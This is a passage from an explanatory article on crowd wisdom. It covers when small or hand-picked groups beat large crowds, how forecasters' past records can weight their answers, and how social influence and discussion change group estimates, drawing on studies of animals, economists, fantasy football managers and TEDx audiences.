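| Economics | 86% | 43% | 73% | 7 | 80% |
| General knowledge | 86% | 38% | 72% | 5 | 77% |

These sizes match Galesic's conclusion that a team of five to nine can be as good as a larger one, or better, when surprising mistakes are possible. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, gives the range as five to seven. But the best size depends on how many of the tasks are easy. If 90% were easy, the best sizes for the four sets would be between 9 and 15, and groups of those sizes would beat a very large crowd by only one to three percentage points.

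To choose a size this way, an organiser would need to know more about the questions than the average accuracy and how often two random people are both right. In the first mixture, with accuracies of 90% and 40%, one person is right 70% of the time and two people are both right 55% of the time. Both figures would be the same if everyone knew the answer to 40% of the questions and the crowd split evenly on the rest. But a majority of any odd size would then be right 70% of the time, so no size would be best. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) studies the same problem for language models and derives upper and lower bounds on the accuracy of larger votes from these two figures alone.

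### A cue that everyone shares

Galesic and colleagues take the hard tasks as given. Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, model one way such tasks could arise. In their model, a group of animals has to choose between two options, such as two feeding sites, with two cues available.

Each animal perceives the first cue separately, as it might with a faint smell, and gets correct information from it with probability r_L. The second cue looks the same to every animal, like a landmark, and is correct with probability r_H. (L and H stand for low and high correlation between what different animals perceive.) Each animal follows the first cue with probability p and the second otherwise. It votes for the option that cue favours, and the majority decides.

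In a very large group, a fraction p × r_L of the animals follow the separate cue and get correct information from it. If that fraction is more than half, they outvote everyone else and the group is always right. The condition for this is

p > 1/(2r_L)

If p is below this threshold, the shared cue determines the result of the vote. Its followers and the correct followers of the separate cue make a majority when the shared cue is correct, but the correct animals are a minority when it is wrong. The accuracy of a very large group therefore equals r_H, the accuracy of the shared cue. This can happen even if most of the group ignores the shared cue.

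*Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* (Kao and Couzin, 2019) gives an example with r_L = 0.65, p = 0.6 and r_H = 0.5. Here p is below the threshold of 1/1.3, or about 0.77, so the majority of a large group tends to follow the shared cue. When that cue is correct, an animal votes correctly with probability 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 = 0.79. When it is wrong, the probability is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39. These two cases match the easy and hard tasks above, and they are equally common because the shared cue is right half the time.

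A single animal is right 59% of the time. Accuracy peaks at 61.7% in groups of five, then falls to about 53% in groups of 51 and 50% in very large groups.

Small groups gain from chance variation because it helps them more when the shared cue is wrong than it hurts them when the cue is correct. When the shared cue is wrong, a group of 51 almost always follows it and is right only about 5% of the time. In a group of five, chance often leads more animals than usual to follow the separate cue, or to get correct information from it, and the group is right 30% of the time. When the shared cue is correct, a group of five is wrong only about 7% of the time.

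In this example, the best group is much more accurate than a very large one but hardly more accurate than a lone animal. If the shared cue is instead correct 90% of the time, the best group has 17 animals and is 91% accurate, which is much better than one animal (75%) but hardly better than a very large group (90%).

Kao and Couzin also tried a version with a single cue whose reliability fluctuates for the whole group at once, as a smell in water might when the current changes. If the reliability sometimes falls below one half, very large groups are right only as often as it is above one half. In this version, the best group size was usually either one animal or a huge group.

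Their paper concludes that accuracy keeps rising with group size in only a minority of environments. In the two-cue model, these make up 31% of all possible values of p and r_L, counted equally, but that percentage doesn't measure how often animals meet such conditions. It also depends heavily on how the animals use the cues. It is 50% if they always follow the more reliable cue, 18% if they follow each cue in proportion to its reliability, and zero if they pick a cue at random.

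A large group can get some of the benefit of a small one by voting in stages. In their 2019 paper, Kao and Couzin split the 51 animals into six individuals and one block of 45. The block decides by majority and then casts one of seven votes. This raises accuracy from 53% to about 58%, because it discards most of the votes that follow the misleading cue. It also discards useful votes, and if all the animals had independent information, splitting them up would make the group less accurate.

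### Changing the voting rule

Large groups do badly in these examples partly because a majority vote ignores the size of the majority. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) argue in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that a large group can avoid this failure by using a suitable threshold. They point out that Condorcet's model has only one kind of error, whereas someone looking for a disease or a predator can either raise a false alarm or miss a real threat.

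Suppose doctors examine scans, of which 60% are healthy and 40% show a disease. Each doctor correctly clears 90% of the healthy scans but spots only 40% of the diseased ones. These are the accuracies from the first table, so a majority vote is again right 72.4% of the time with three doctors and 66.2% with 25. If the group instead reports a disease whenever more than a quarter of the doctors see one, 25 doctors are right about 96% of the time. Marshall and colleagues show that with any threshold between the false-alarm rate (10% here) and the detection rate (40%), a group's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

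The solution works because all the hard cases in this example have the same correct answer, "disease". If some healthy scans also looked diseased to most doctors, lowering the threshold would add false alarms. The calculation also assumes that every diseased scan is equally hard to spot. If a few tumours are invisible to almost everyone, no threshold will find them without flagging many healthy people. According to *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups*, most animal groups probably could not count votes and adjust the threshold to group size and the reliability of the cues, as the best possible rule requires.

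A human organiser can also report the share of votes as a probability instead of announcing a winner. If 60% of the crowd says yes, the forecast is a 60% chance of yes. In the first mixture of easy and hard tasks, the average Brier score of such forecasts is 0.30 with one voter, 0.20 with three, 0.18 with five and 0.15 with the whole crowd. The people and questions are the same, but the forecast is now a mean and the error is squared, so the argument for asking everyone applies again.

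### How much of this is modelling

Most of the case for small groups comes from calculations. In the four task sets, individual accuracy on easy and hard tasks came from real data, but group accuracy came from theory. The animals in the two-cue model are hypothetical. The studies of jars, books and films used real guesses, but small groups had an advantage only on measures that don't penalise large errors heavily.

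The opposite effects of extra votes on easy and hard cases appear in real data. Mattei and Garreau trained a neural network to tell melanomas from harmless skin lesions, and randomly switched off parts of it to get many slightly different predictions for each image. As they averaged more predictions, accuracy rose on images that the average of a very large number would get right and fell on those it would get wrong. Accuracy over all the images showed no clear trend.

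The closest to a direct test with people is an intelligence test that Vercammen and colleagues gave to online workers, because its questions range from very easy to very hard. The researchers collected about 135 answers per question and drew random groups of 1 to 24. If many of the hard questions had a popular wrong answer, scores should have peaked at a small group size and then fallen. Instead, they rose by smaller and smaller amounts as groups grew, with no clear peak. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small decline, with a 90% confidence interval of 114 to 132 for groups of about 20. The questions also had more than two possible answers, so wrong votes could split. Still, this is evidence that a mixture of easy and hard questions doesn't by itself give small groups an advantage.

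Newer models also give the idea only limited support. In *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes*, Bate, Pilgrim and Mann (2026) simulated individuals who gather information until they feel sure and who can see when others decide. The average member was most accurate in a group of limited size, but the majority's choice kept getting more accurate as groups grew, so an organiser who wants a single answer would still prefer the largest group.

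*An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (Wang, Su and Plotkin, 2026) simulates about 10,000 individuals who each see one factor that affects an outcome and who learn by imitating more successful neighbours. When the factors add up, one big vote works best. When they interact, so that a factor can count for or against an outcome depending on the others, a single vote does no better than chance. The population is then most accurate when it votes in an intermediate number of groups and the groups' verdicts are combined. Everybody still votes, so the result doesn't support asking fewer people.

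An organiser who has the votes and correct answers from past questions can draw random groups of different sizes from those votes and see how often each size was right. Without such a record, a group of five to nine is a reasonable choice for yes-or-no decisions, mainly because it requires few people and already gets most easy questions right. A small group may also be right when the whole crowd is wrong, but this is a weaker reason to use one, since it happens only by chance and nobody can tell at the time whether it has.

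## Can a hand-picked few do better than everyone?

A small random group beats the whole crowd only by luck. An organiser who knows how accurate people have been in the past can instead rank them and average the answers of the top few. Mannes, Soll and Larrick, in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, typically average three to six people. Choosing one would mean following the top-ranked person, and choosing all N would give the ordinary average.

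### Skill against cancelling

Choosing only the most skilled people raises the group's average skill but leaves fewer errors to cancel each other out. Many people overlook this cancelling. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about a committee of five who predict attendance at a film series. The best member misses by 10 people on average, and the others by 20, 30, 40 and 50. When asked how far off the average of all five forecasts would be, 67 of the 96 answered 30, the average of the five individual errors. That would be right only if all five always erred in the same direction.

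If the errors are independent and unbiased, the mean squared error of an average is the sum of the members' mean squared errors divided by k². Treating the five figures as typical misses, the whole committee has a mean squared error of (100 + 400 + 900 + 1,600 + 2,500)/25 = 220, or a typical miss of 14.8. The table shows the typical miss for smaller groups, depending on how well the organiser can rank the members. In the last column, the ranking is correct for 80% of films and random for the rest.

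| People averaged | Ranking always correct | Ranking worthless | Ranking correct 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 33.2 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 19.1 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 13.7 | 16.6 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 |

The organiser should follow the best member if the ranking is perfect and skill differs this much, and ask everyone if the ranking is worthless. A select crowd is the best choice between these extremes, although here its advantage is less than one person per film.

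Following the top-ranked member beats averaging all five only if the ranking is correct more than 88% of the time. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2014) similarly concludes that, for crowds in general, a single judge beats the average only if the organiser is almost certain to pick a very skilled one. Soll (2013) says that following one expert can work well when skill varies a lot, as long as the organiser finds one of the better judges. Mannes and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people can usually identify the better members of a group, but not the best one.

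If errors are independent, adding the next person on the list improves the group's average estimate as long as that person's squared error is below (2 + 1/k) × s, where k is the number of people already chosen and s is their average squared error. In a large group, this limit is about twice s.

The *Wall Street Journal* used to rank its panel of about 50 economists every six months. In January 2006 it named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate forecaster of the previous half-year. Over the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation. A company that had based its plans on his forecasts would have done worse than one that had followed the typical panel member.

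### Laboratory guesses and economic forecasts

Mannes and colleagues tested the rule on two collections of data. One had 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, from nearly 1,400 people in 40 laboratory data sets. The other had about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators between 1969 and 2009, from the same survey of professional forecasters that Diebold and colleagues later used. Mannes and colleagues ranked people either on their latest answer alone or on their whole record, then checked how the top-ranked people did on the next question. In the table, an error of 1 equals the average error of a single person.

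| | Laboratory, latest answer | Laboratory, whole record | Economists, latest answer | Economists, whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked person | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Top few (average over groups of 2 to 10) | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Everyone | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The top few clearly beat the top-ranked person in all four comparisons. Their advantage over the full crowd's average was much smaller, and in the laboratory they had none when ranked on only one past answer. When people in the laboratory were ranked on their whole records, it took the top seven to beat the full crowd convincingly. Among economists, the top three were enough when ranked on their latest forecast, and the top six when ranked on their whole record.

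The economic results may be somewhat better than an organiser could achieve in practice. The survey is quarterly and these forecasts look six months ahead, so an organiser can't yet score the last survey's forecasts when the new ones arrive and would have to use older rankings.

Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem because its surveys were six months apart. Eighty students were paid according to how well they predicted a US interest rate, using the forecasts of 11 economists from the *Wall Street Journal* panel. Before each of 24 rounds, they saw how the economists had just done. Students who had to choose between one economist and the average of all 11 picked a single economist 80% of the time. Students who could also average any subset averaged a subset 59% of the time, most often just two economists.

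Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging all 11 economists every time, which gave an average error of 0.48 percentage points. Always averaging the top two economists from the previous round gave a larger error, 0.51, while averaging the top three gave 0.47. Six was the best number to choose, though nobody could have known that beforehand, and its error of 0.46 was only a few per cent lower than that of the full average.

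The published version, *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), extended the tests to 90 data sets and added simulations. It found that averaging the top five was accurate in a wide range of settings, though the gain over the whole crowd was modest. *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (Olsson and Loveday, 2015) reports that the best sizes in the published results ranged from about 5 to 13, so five is a rule of thumb rather than a calculated optimum. Soll told the Fuqua School of Business that the method is meant for choosing from perhaps 30 to 100 people.

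### Sixty thousand football managers

A select crowd can be large. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2014) studied an online game in which people manage imaginary teams of real English Premier League footballers. Each week a manager names one player as captain, and that player's points count double. The study treated these choices as votes, and a group's captain for the week was the player with the most votes. The group's score was the total its captains earned over the 38 weeks of the 2012/13 season.

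They tested 61,635 managers who had played in earlier seasons, and ranked them by how many seasons they had played and how well they had placed. They built the ranking formula using data from earlier seasons and other managers, so the test was a real prediction.

| Whose captain | Points over the season |
|---|---|
| One random manager | 212 |
| One random manager from the top 100 | 277 |
| Most popular choice of all 61,635 | about 280 |
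| Most popular choice of any top-ranked group of up to 10,000 | over 300 |

About 30 randomly chosen managers were enough to match the full crowd. Voting therefore accounted for most of the improvement over a single manager, and selection added at least another 20 points. Of the 10,000 top-ranked managers, 93% did not pass 300 points on their own, but their joint choice did. Giving more weight to the better managers' votes made little difference.

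The finding that every top-ranked group beat 300 is less impressive than it sounds, because the groups overlap (the top 10,000 include the top 1,000) and they all played the same single season. A few lucky weeks could have lifted all of them.

Goldstein and colleagues also built a model to show why adding informed people can make a vote worse. Managers choose independently between two players, and the manager ranked m picks the better one with probability

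½ + 0.3 × 0.98^(m − 1)

The best manager is right 80% of the time, the 60th-best about 59% and the 100th-best about 54%. Every manager is better than a coin toss, but a majority vote is most accurate with 61 managers, when it is right more than 99% of the time. Any size from about 40 to 80 does almost as well. Accuracy drops to about 83% with 1,001 managers and to about 62% with 10,001.

This happens because the managers' combined advantage over coin-tossing is limited. The sum of 0.3, 0.3 × 0.98, 0.3 × 0.98² and so on never exceeds 15, so even an enormous group can expect at most 15 more correct votes than half. But the chance variation in the vote keeps growing as the group grows, and for 10,001 managers it is about 50 votes either way. This doesn't contradict Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right.

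The model gives a rule for when to stop adding people. Call a manager's probability of being right, minus one half, their edge. With roughly equal noise in each vote, a group's accuracy depends on the sum of its members' edges divided by √k. A newcomer whose edge is x times the group's average raises this figure only if (k + x)/√(k + 1) is at least √k, or

x ≥ √(k² + k) − k

The right-hand side is close to one half for all but the smallest groups. If the current members are right 70% of the time on average, a new member who is right 60% of the time is worth adding, but one who is right 59% of the time is not. Goldstein and colleagues summarize the rule as adding anyone who is not "half bad".

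They also suggest that better managers may already have taken the weaker managers' information into account. Counting the weaker managers' votes would then count that information twice.

### Who improves the crowd?

Ranking people by past accuracy can be misleading if they answered different questions, because some questions are easier than others. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) instead measures each person's contribution to the crowd, by calculating how much worse or better the crowd's average forecast scores when that person is left out.

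For example, suppose ten people's forecasts of an event average 60%, and the event happens. The crowd's squared error is 0.16. Leaving out someone who said 90% lowers the average to 56.7% and raises the error to 0.188, so that person helped. Leaving out someone who said 30% lowers the error to 0.134, so that person hurt. If all ten had said 90%, everyone would have scored well but had a contribution of zero. People therefore make large contributions mainly by being right when the crowd is wrong.

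Budescu and Chen analysed 1,233 volunteers who forecast 104 yes-or-no events in politics, business and other fields. They calculated weights only for the 420 people who had forecast at least ten events, because a shorter record depends too much on luck. About 220 of these people made a positive contribution. Budescu and Chen scored forecasts from 0 to 100, and the table shows these scores converted to Brier scores.

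| Forecasts combined | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All 1,233, plain mean | 0.164 |
| The 420 with ten or more events, plain mean | 0.163 |
| The roughly 220 positive contributors, plain mean | 0.135 |
| The same people, weighted by contribution | 0.117 |
| The 420, weighted by their own past scores | 0.227 |
| The top 220 by past score, weighted by score | 0.199 |

To test the weights on each event, the researchers calculated them from all the other events, including later ones. A stricter test used 90 new events and only the results known at the time. The plain mean scored 0.164 and the contribution weights 0.121, and the weights did better on 71 of the 90 events. The exception was economic events, where the weighted forecast was worse than the plain mean (0.214 against 0.163), though there were only 16 of them.

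Weighting people by their own past scores did worse than treating everyone equally. Budescu and Chen explain that forecasters tend to do well and badly on the same events, so individual scores are a poor guide to who knows more. This explains why the weights might not help, but not why they made the forecasts so much worse. In Mannes and colleagues' laboratory data, where everyone in a data set had answered all its questions, plain past accuracy was a useful guide.

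Budescu and Chen also tested their method on euro-area economic forecasts from 1999 to 2011. For inflation, a plain average of the top six contributors did best, while using fewer than three did worse than using everyone. For growth, neither the full average nor the weighted one beat simply giving every range of outcomes the same probability, which suggests that nobody in the crowd knew enough for selection to help.

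Skill also didn't carry over well between inflation and growth. Only 27% of forecasters made positive contributions on both and 32% on neither, so 59% had the same result on both, compared with about half expected by chance. A good record on inflation is therefore only a weak reason to trust someone's growth forecasts.

### The best of Metaculus

On the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters chosen by track record did not beat the crowd. For each yes-or-no question, an employee of the site ranked the people who had forecast it by the reputation they had before it opened, and took the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. The employee then combined their forecasts the same way the site computes its community prediction.

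None of these top groups clearly beat the full community, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters they did worse on average. The top five did worse than the rest of the forecasters, and the top 30 beat the rest only on questions with fewer than 200 participants. Removing the 5 to 30 people with the lowest reputations made the forecasts slightly worse.

This is a setback for the select-crowd rule, but the comparison favours large groups because the site scores a forecast over the whole life of a question. The last forecasts of five people may be long out of date, while a large crowd usually includes some recent ones. The reputation score is also an imperfect guide to skill. It depends partly on participation, and newcomers start below zero, so removing the lowest-ranked people may remove newcomers instead of bad forecasters.

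Past records were still of some use, however. Another Metaculus formula includes everyone but gives more weight to people with good records, and it pushes the result towards 0% or 100%. It beat the community prediction in most comparisons. Some of that improvement may come from the push towards the extremes, so the comparisons don't show how much the weights alone helped.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) is more favourable to selection. It compares prediction markets with polls that ask people for probabilities, and finds them equally good at identifying elite forecasters. It also finds that using "superforecasters", people chosen for outstanding records, helps in both systems. It recommends that managers move towards small, select crowds.

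The two results may be compatible. The Metaculus groups existed only in the analysis, and their members forecast whenever they felt like it. An organisation that recruits an elite panel can pay its members, require them to update their forecasts and let them discuss the questions. Its panel may do better partly because the members work harder, not just because of how they were selected.

### When the best people make the same mistakes

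Top performers may be more alike than the rest of the crowd, since they may have reached the top by using the same good sources and methods. If the members of a very large crowd each have a squared error of 100, with an error correlation of 0.3 and no shared lean, the earlier formula gives the crowd's average a squared error of 30. Five excellent members might have a squared error of only 64 each.

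| Error correlation among the top five | Squared error of their average |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.9 |
| 0.3 | 28.2 |
| 0.5 | 38.4 |

If the five hand-picked people are no more alike than anyone else, they narrowly beat the crowd, but they lose once the correlation among them passes about 0.34. Correlation that high is a realistic concern. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), for instance, found that even highly accurate forecasters were often wrong on the same questions.

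Extra similarity among the people selected makes a select crowd less accurate, but correlation across the whole crowd strengthens the case for selection, because the additional people then have less to offer. If the errors of any two of the five film forecasters had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all five would typically miss by 23.7 people and the average of the top three by 16.7.

An organiser can allow for this by judging whole groups instead of individuals. Olsson and Loveday compared ten selection methods on US and euro-area economic forecasts. The best method started with everyone and repeatedly removed the person whose absence most improved the accuracy of the group's average on past forecasts. It ended with about ten people, and its squared error was 26% lower than the whole crowd's. The best versions of plain ranking reduced squared error by 16%.

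These gains may be hard to reproduce. The researchers chose each group from a single quarter's forecasts, which ought to reward luck. Many of the forecasts were for a calendar year, so people were often predicting the same year's figure in consecutive quarters. Those who were close in spring, even by luck, would probably still be close in summer, but an organiser wouldn't learn who they were until the year was over.

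### How long must the record be?

Short records mostly reflect luck. If 50 people predict ten football matches by tossing a coin, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them gets eight or more right. Someone with real skill, who is right 60% of the time, has only a 17% chance of doing that well. Even after 100 matches, this person has a 7% chance of being behind a given coin-tosser.

Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, give the most direct estimate of how many past forecasts are needed to justify unequal weights. They developed a statistical test for whether past data justify such weights and applied it to eight or nine euro-area economists at a time, using records of different lengths. For inflation, about 32 past forecasts per person were enough to trust weights calculated from everyone's past errors, and somewhat fewer were enough for Budescu and Chen's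 contribution weights. For unemployment, the error-based weights needed about 48 and the contribution weights about 40.

At one forecast per quarter, 32 forecasts would take eight years and 48 would take twelve. Huang and colleagues' data included several forecasts per quarter, for one and two years ahead, so the records covered less time. But these forecasts overlap, so each new one adds less information than a forecast on a separate question would. The researchers also left out 2008 and 2009, when the financial crisis could have disrupted the rankings. Both choices suggest an organiser may need more than 32 to 48 forecasts.

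The number of past judgments needed also depends on how much people differ and how complicated the weights are. Huang and colleagues tried their test on eight methods in simulations with five judges. For four of these methods, including a simple average of the top three judges, the test detected a real improvement over the plain average 53% of the time with 32 past judgments per person, 83% with 64 and 99% with 128.

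A longer record isn't always better, because skill and circumstances change. In Olsson and Loveday's comparison, ranking economists on the last quarter or the last four quarters reduced the squared error by 16%, ranking them on eight quarters reduced it by 9%, and using all past quarters gave no improvement. Overlapping forecasts probably exaggerate the advantage of recent records.

The value of a track record depends on how much evidence it contains, not how many months it covers. One season of fantasy football can reveal a fair amount about a manager's skill because it reflects hundreds of individual performances, whereas ten yes-or-no questions reveal little. An organiser with fewer than about 30 scored answers per person has no strong reason to depart from the full average, unless the differences in skill are very large.

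Without records, an organiser might ask people how much they know or give them a test. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* tried both. In one of its studies, 32 people, about a tenth of the sample, called themselves extremely knowledgeable, and their combined predictions were worse than the whole sample's. On the study's 14-question knowledge test, 116 people got every answer right, so the test could not pick out a small elite. The majority vote of these high scorers was exactly as accurate as the whole sample's.

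## What happens when the first answers influence the rest?

Most of the calculations so far assume that people form their answers separately. If they can see or hear each other's answers, a few early or prominent people can shift the final average, even when the organiser asks everyone.

### A head start

Suppose 100 people guess the weight of an ox aloud, one after another. Each announces a number halfway between their private guess and the average of the answers so far. The first person says 1,300 lb, and the other 99 privately think 1,200 lb. The second person announces 1,250, which makes the average 1,275. The third announces 1,237.5, and the average drops to 1,262.5. It is 1,235 after ten people and 1,211 after all 100. If everyone had written down their private guess instead, the average would have been 1,201.

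The first guess ends up with 11% of the weight instead of 1%. If each later person moves a fraction w of the way towards the running average, the weight of the first guess after N people is

(1 + w)/2 × (2 + w)/3 × … × (N − 1 + w)/N

When the third person speaks, for example, the average of the first two answers contributes directly to the new average with a weight of 2/3, and adds another w/3 through its influence on the third answer. The table shows the effect on a crowd of 100 who speak in random order.

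| Move towards the running average | Weight of first guess | Weight of first ten | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 100 |
| 20% | 3% | 16% | 94 |
| 50% | 11% | 32% | 42 |
| 80% | 43% | 64% | 5 |

Asking the whole crowd normally removes sampling error, but some remains when early answers influence later ones, because chance decides who speaks first. With a move of 50%, the final average is typically as far from the crowd centre as the mean of 42 randomly chosen people who answered separately. If private guesses have a standard deviation of 75 lb, this distance is about 9 lb.

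An organiser can keep early answers from influencing later ones by collecting everyone's first answer privately. If people then see the average and all move the same fraction of the way towards it, their answers get closer together but the average doesn't change.

### Closer together, but hardly closer to the truth

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, with 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and answered six questions five times each. The questions were about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country registered in 2006. Students earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth. Between rounds they saw the average of the group's last answers, all 12 individual answers, or nothing.

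Students who saw other people's answers gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but the group's collective error (measured from the geometric mean) didn't fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an observer had to include, on average, about one more estimate on each side of the middle to enclose it.

The word "undermine" in the paper's title is a bit strong. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the spread of answers shrinks and the collective error doesn't change, the individual answers must have become more accurate on average. According to Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, another researcher's later reanalysis confirmed that they had. So some of the students' extra confidence was justified. The danger is that an outsider who sees 12 similar answers will take their agreement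 as evidence that the group is right.

Becker also argues that the experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement in the group's estimate. The collective error did fall slightly, mostly among students who saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues explain this as a side effect of the average they displayed. The geometric mean of the first answers was too low on all six questions, but students saw the arithmetic mean, which was usually far too high and pulled the low answers up. On the question about murders, the geometric mean was 174, the arithmetic mean was 838, and the true number was 198.

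### With and without a dominant member

The network experiment that Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published in 2017 was much larger, with 1,360 people recruited online. They estimated things like the calories in a plate of food or the candies in a jar. Most were in networks of 40, where they answered once alone and then twice more after seeing the average answer of their connections. Everyone had the same number of connections in 13 of the networks, while in another 13 one central member had far more than anyone else.

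In the equal networks, the spread of answers fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group's median fell by 12% and that of its mean by 10%.

It is surprising that the mean improved, because it wouldn't have moved at all if everyone had shifted by the same fraction. To see what could move it, suppose that the truth is 1,200 lb and two people guess 1,210 and 1,310. The first moves 20% of the way towards their average of 1,260 and the second moves 60%. Their new answers are 1,220 and 1,280, and the average has dropped to 1,250. When everyone sees the group's mean, the general rule is

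new mean = old mean − covariance between people's guesses and the fraction they move

so the mean shifts towards the guesses of the more stubborn people. Becker reports that people with larger errors changed their answers more (a correlation of 0.41). Part of that correlation is automatic, since someone far from the average changes a lot even when moving by the same fraction as everyone else. But that can't explain the improvement in the mean, which suggests that accurate people really were more stubborn. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, propose using this stubbornness to find the better-informed members of a crowd.

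In the networks with a central member, whether the group improved depended largely on whether that person's first guess pulled the average towards the truth. Overall, these groups were about as likely to get worse as to improve.

A dominant member may help more often when guesses are very skewed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, model a group's final answer as

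ω × (the dominant member's guess) + (1 − ω) × (the group's mean)

where ω is the extra weight of a dominant member picked at random. Take the jar of about 22,000 objects from Kao and colleagues' experiment, for which the crowd's mean was about 27,600. About 74% of people guessed less than that. With ω at one third, any of them would bring the group's answer closer to the truth. The median guesser, at 11,800, would bring it to about 22,300, which is almost exactly right.

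Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker, with 2,885 people in total. Groups were more likely to improve after interacting when their first guesses were skewed. The test is indirect, because it assumes that any interaction gives some people more influence than others.

The advantage also depends on how the organiser measures success. A random dominant member of the jar crowd usually helps, but occasionally guesses 100,000 or more and ruins the estimate. These rare guesses raise the root mean squared error from about 5,600 objects to about 20,000. In this formula, a randomly chosen dominant member always increases the mean squared error, for the same reason that a small random group does.

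### The first to make up their minds

Early answers can mislead an organiser even if nobody sees anyone else's. In *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions*, Stickler, Ott and colleagues (2023) model a group choosing between two options. Each member collects clues until they reach a fixed level of confidence in one option, then decides. Some clues, like a news report, reach everybody at once, and others reach only one person.

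Suppose two people use clues to choose between options. Each clue is right 73% of the time, and each person decides once one option is two clues ahead. Someone working alone is right 88% of the time. If half the clues are shared on average, whoever decides first is right 86% of the time. The gap is bigger in larger groups, where early deciders can be up to 20% less accurate than late ones, though they all feel equally sure.

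A person who decides before everyone else has probably relied heavily on shared clues, while private clues that pointed the other way delayed the others. This happens more often when the shared clues are wrong, because private clues tend to point to the truth.

Waiting for more replies may not fix this. In the simulations, a majority vote of the first fifth of the group was only slightly more accurate than the first decider, even when only a small share of the clues was common. It could be less accurate than one person picked at random. If all the clues were private, the first fifth would be as accurate as any other fifth.

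The result depends on everyone having equally good information. Stickler and colleagues note that when some people have better sources, they tend to decide sooner, so early answers can be more accurate. An organiser who closes a poll early needs some idea whether the quick replies come from experts or from people who all read the same headline.

### Groups of five in Buenos Aires

In the experiments on numerical estimates described so far, people exchanged only numbers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues let people talk. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in 2015, 5,180 audience members wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

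Only 280 groups (1,400 people) returned complete answers. Among these, the average of four groups' agreed answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of all 1,400 initial estimates. Answers from one or two groups were no more accurate than the average of their 5 or 10 members' initial estimates, but the average of three groups' answers was more accurate than the average of their 15 members' initial estimates.

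An average of 1,400 people's answers has very little sampling error, so an average of four groups' answers could be more accurate only if it was less biased. The answers groups agreed on were less biased than the averages of their members' first guesses. Discussion also pushed different groups' answers further apart, which would explain why one or two groups weren't enough. Averaging a few groups removed much of this variation.

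The same pattern appeared in the final individual answers. Averaging the final answers of five people from five different groups was more accurate than averaging all the initial estimates. Picking people from different groups rather than the same group reduced the error by 26% on average, because people who have talked to each other make similar mistakes.

A second chance to answer doesn't explain the gain, since the average improved by less than 3% on the questions that nobody discussed. Navajas and colleagues also tried to reproduce the groups' answers with seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, but the groups' real answers were more accurate than those from any of the rules. In a second experiment with 100 students, the participants mostly reported sharing arguments and reasoning together. The average of four of these groups was more accurate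 than the average of all 5,180 initial estimates from the event.

The comparison has limits. It uses only four questions, and its benchmark is the mean, which can be inaccurate when guesses are skewed, although the researchers first removed extreme outliers. The very high statistical significance they report comes from drawing repeated samples from the same people.

### Breaking the question into pieces

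The finding has held up fairly well. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) lists replications from 2021, 2022 and 2024. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Charreau and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the groups did well by using Fermi estimation, which splits a hard quantity into parts that are easier to estimate. For example, a group asked how many countries lie in the Southern Hemisphere could count those in South America, Africa and Oceania separately and add them up.

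In an experiment with 240 people, groups told to break the problem down were more accurate than groups told to combine their first guesses. In another experiment, with 160 people, the method helped more when people used it together than when they used it alone. These experiments are better evidence than the 2015 questionnaire because the researchers assigned the method instead of asking people afterwards what they had done.

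The 2026 work on artificial crowds repeated the procedure with small language models from three companies. Groups of three different models estimated the number of disks in a jar more accurately after discussion than after only receiving each other's numbers. Discussion did not improve accuracy in groups of three copies of the same model.

### Steering people away from a known error

The students in Zurich improved slightly because the average they saw happened to be too high. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) produced a similar effect on purpose in *Crowd control*. They knew from earlier experiments that people underestimate large quantities in a fairly regular way. The logarithm of the median guess is about 0.9 times the logarithm of the truth, so if the true number is 100,000, the median guess is about 32,000.

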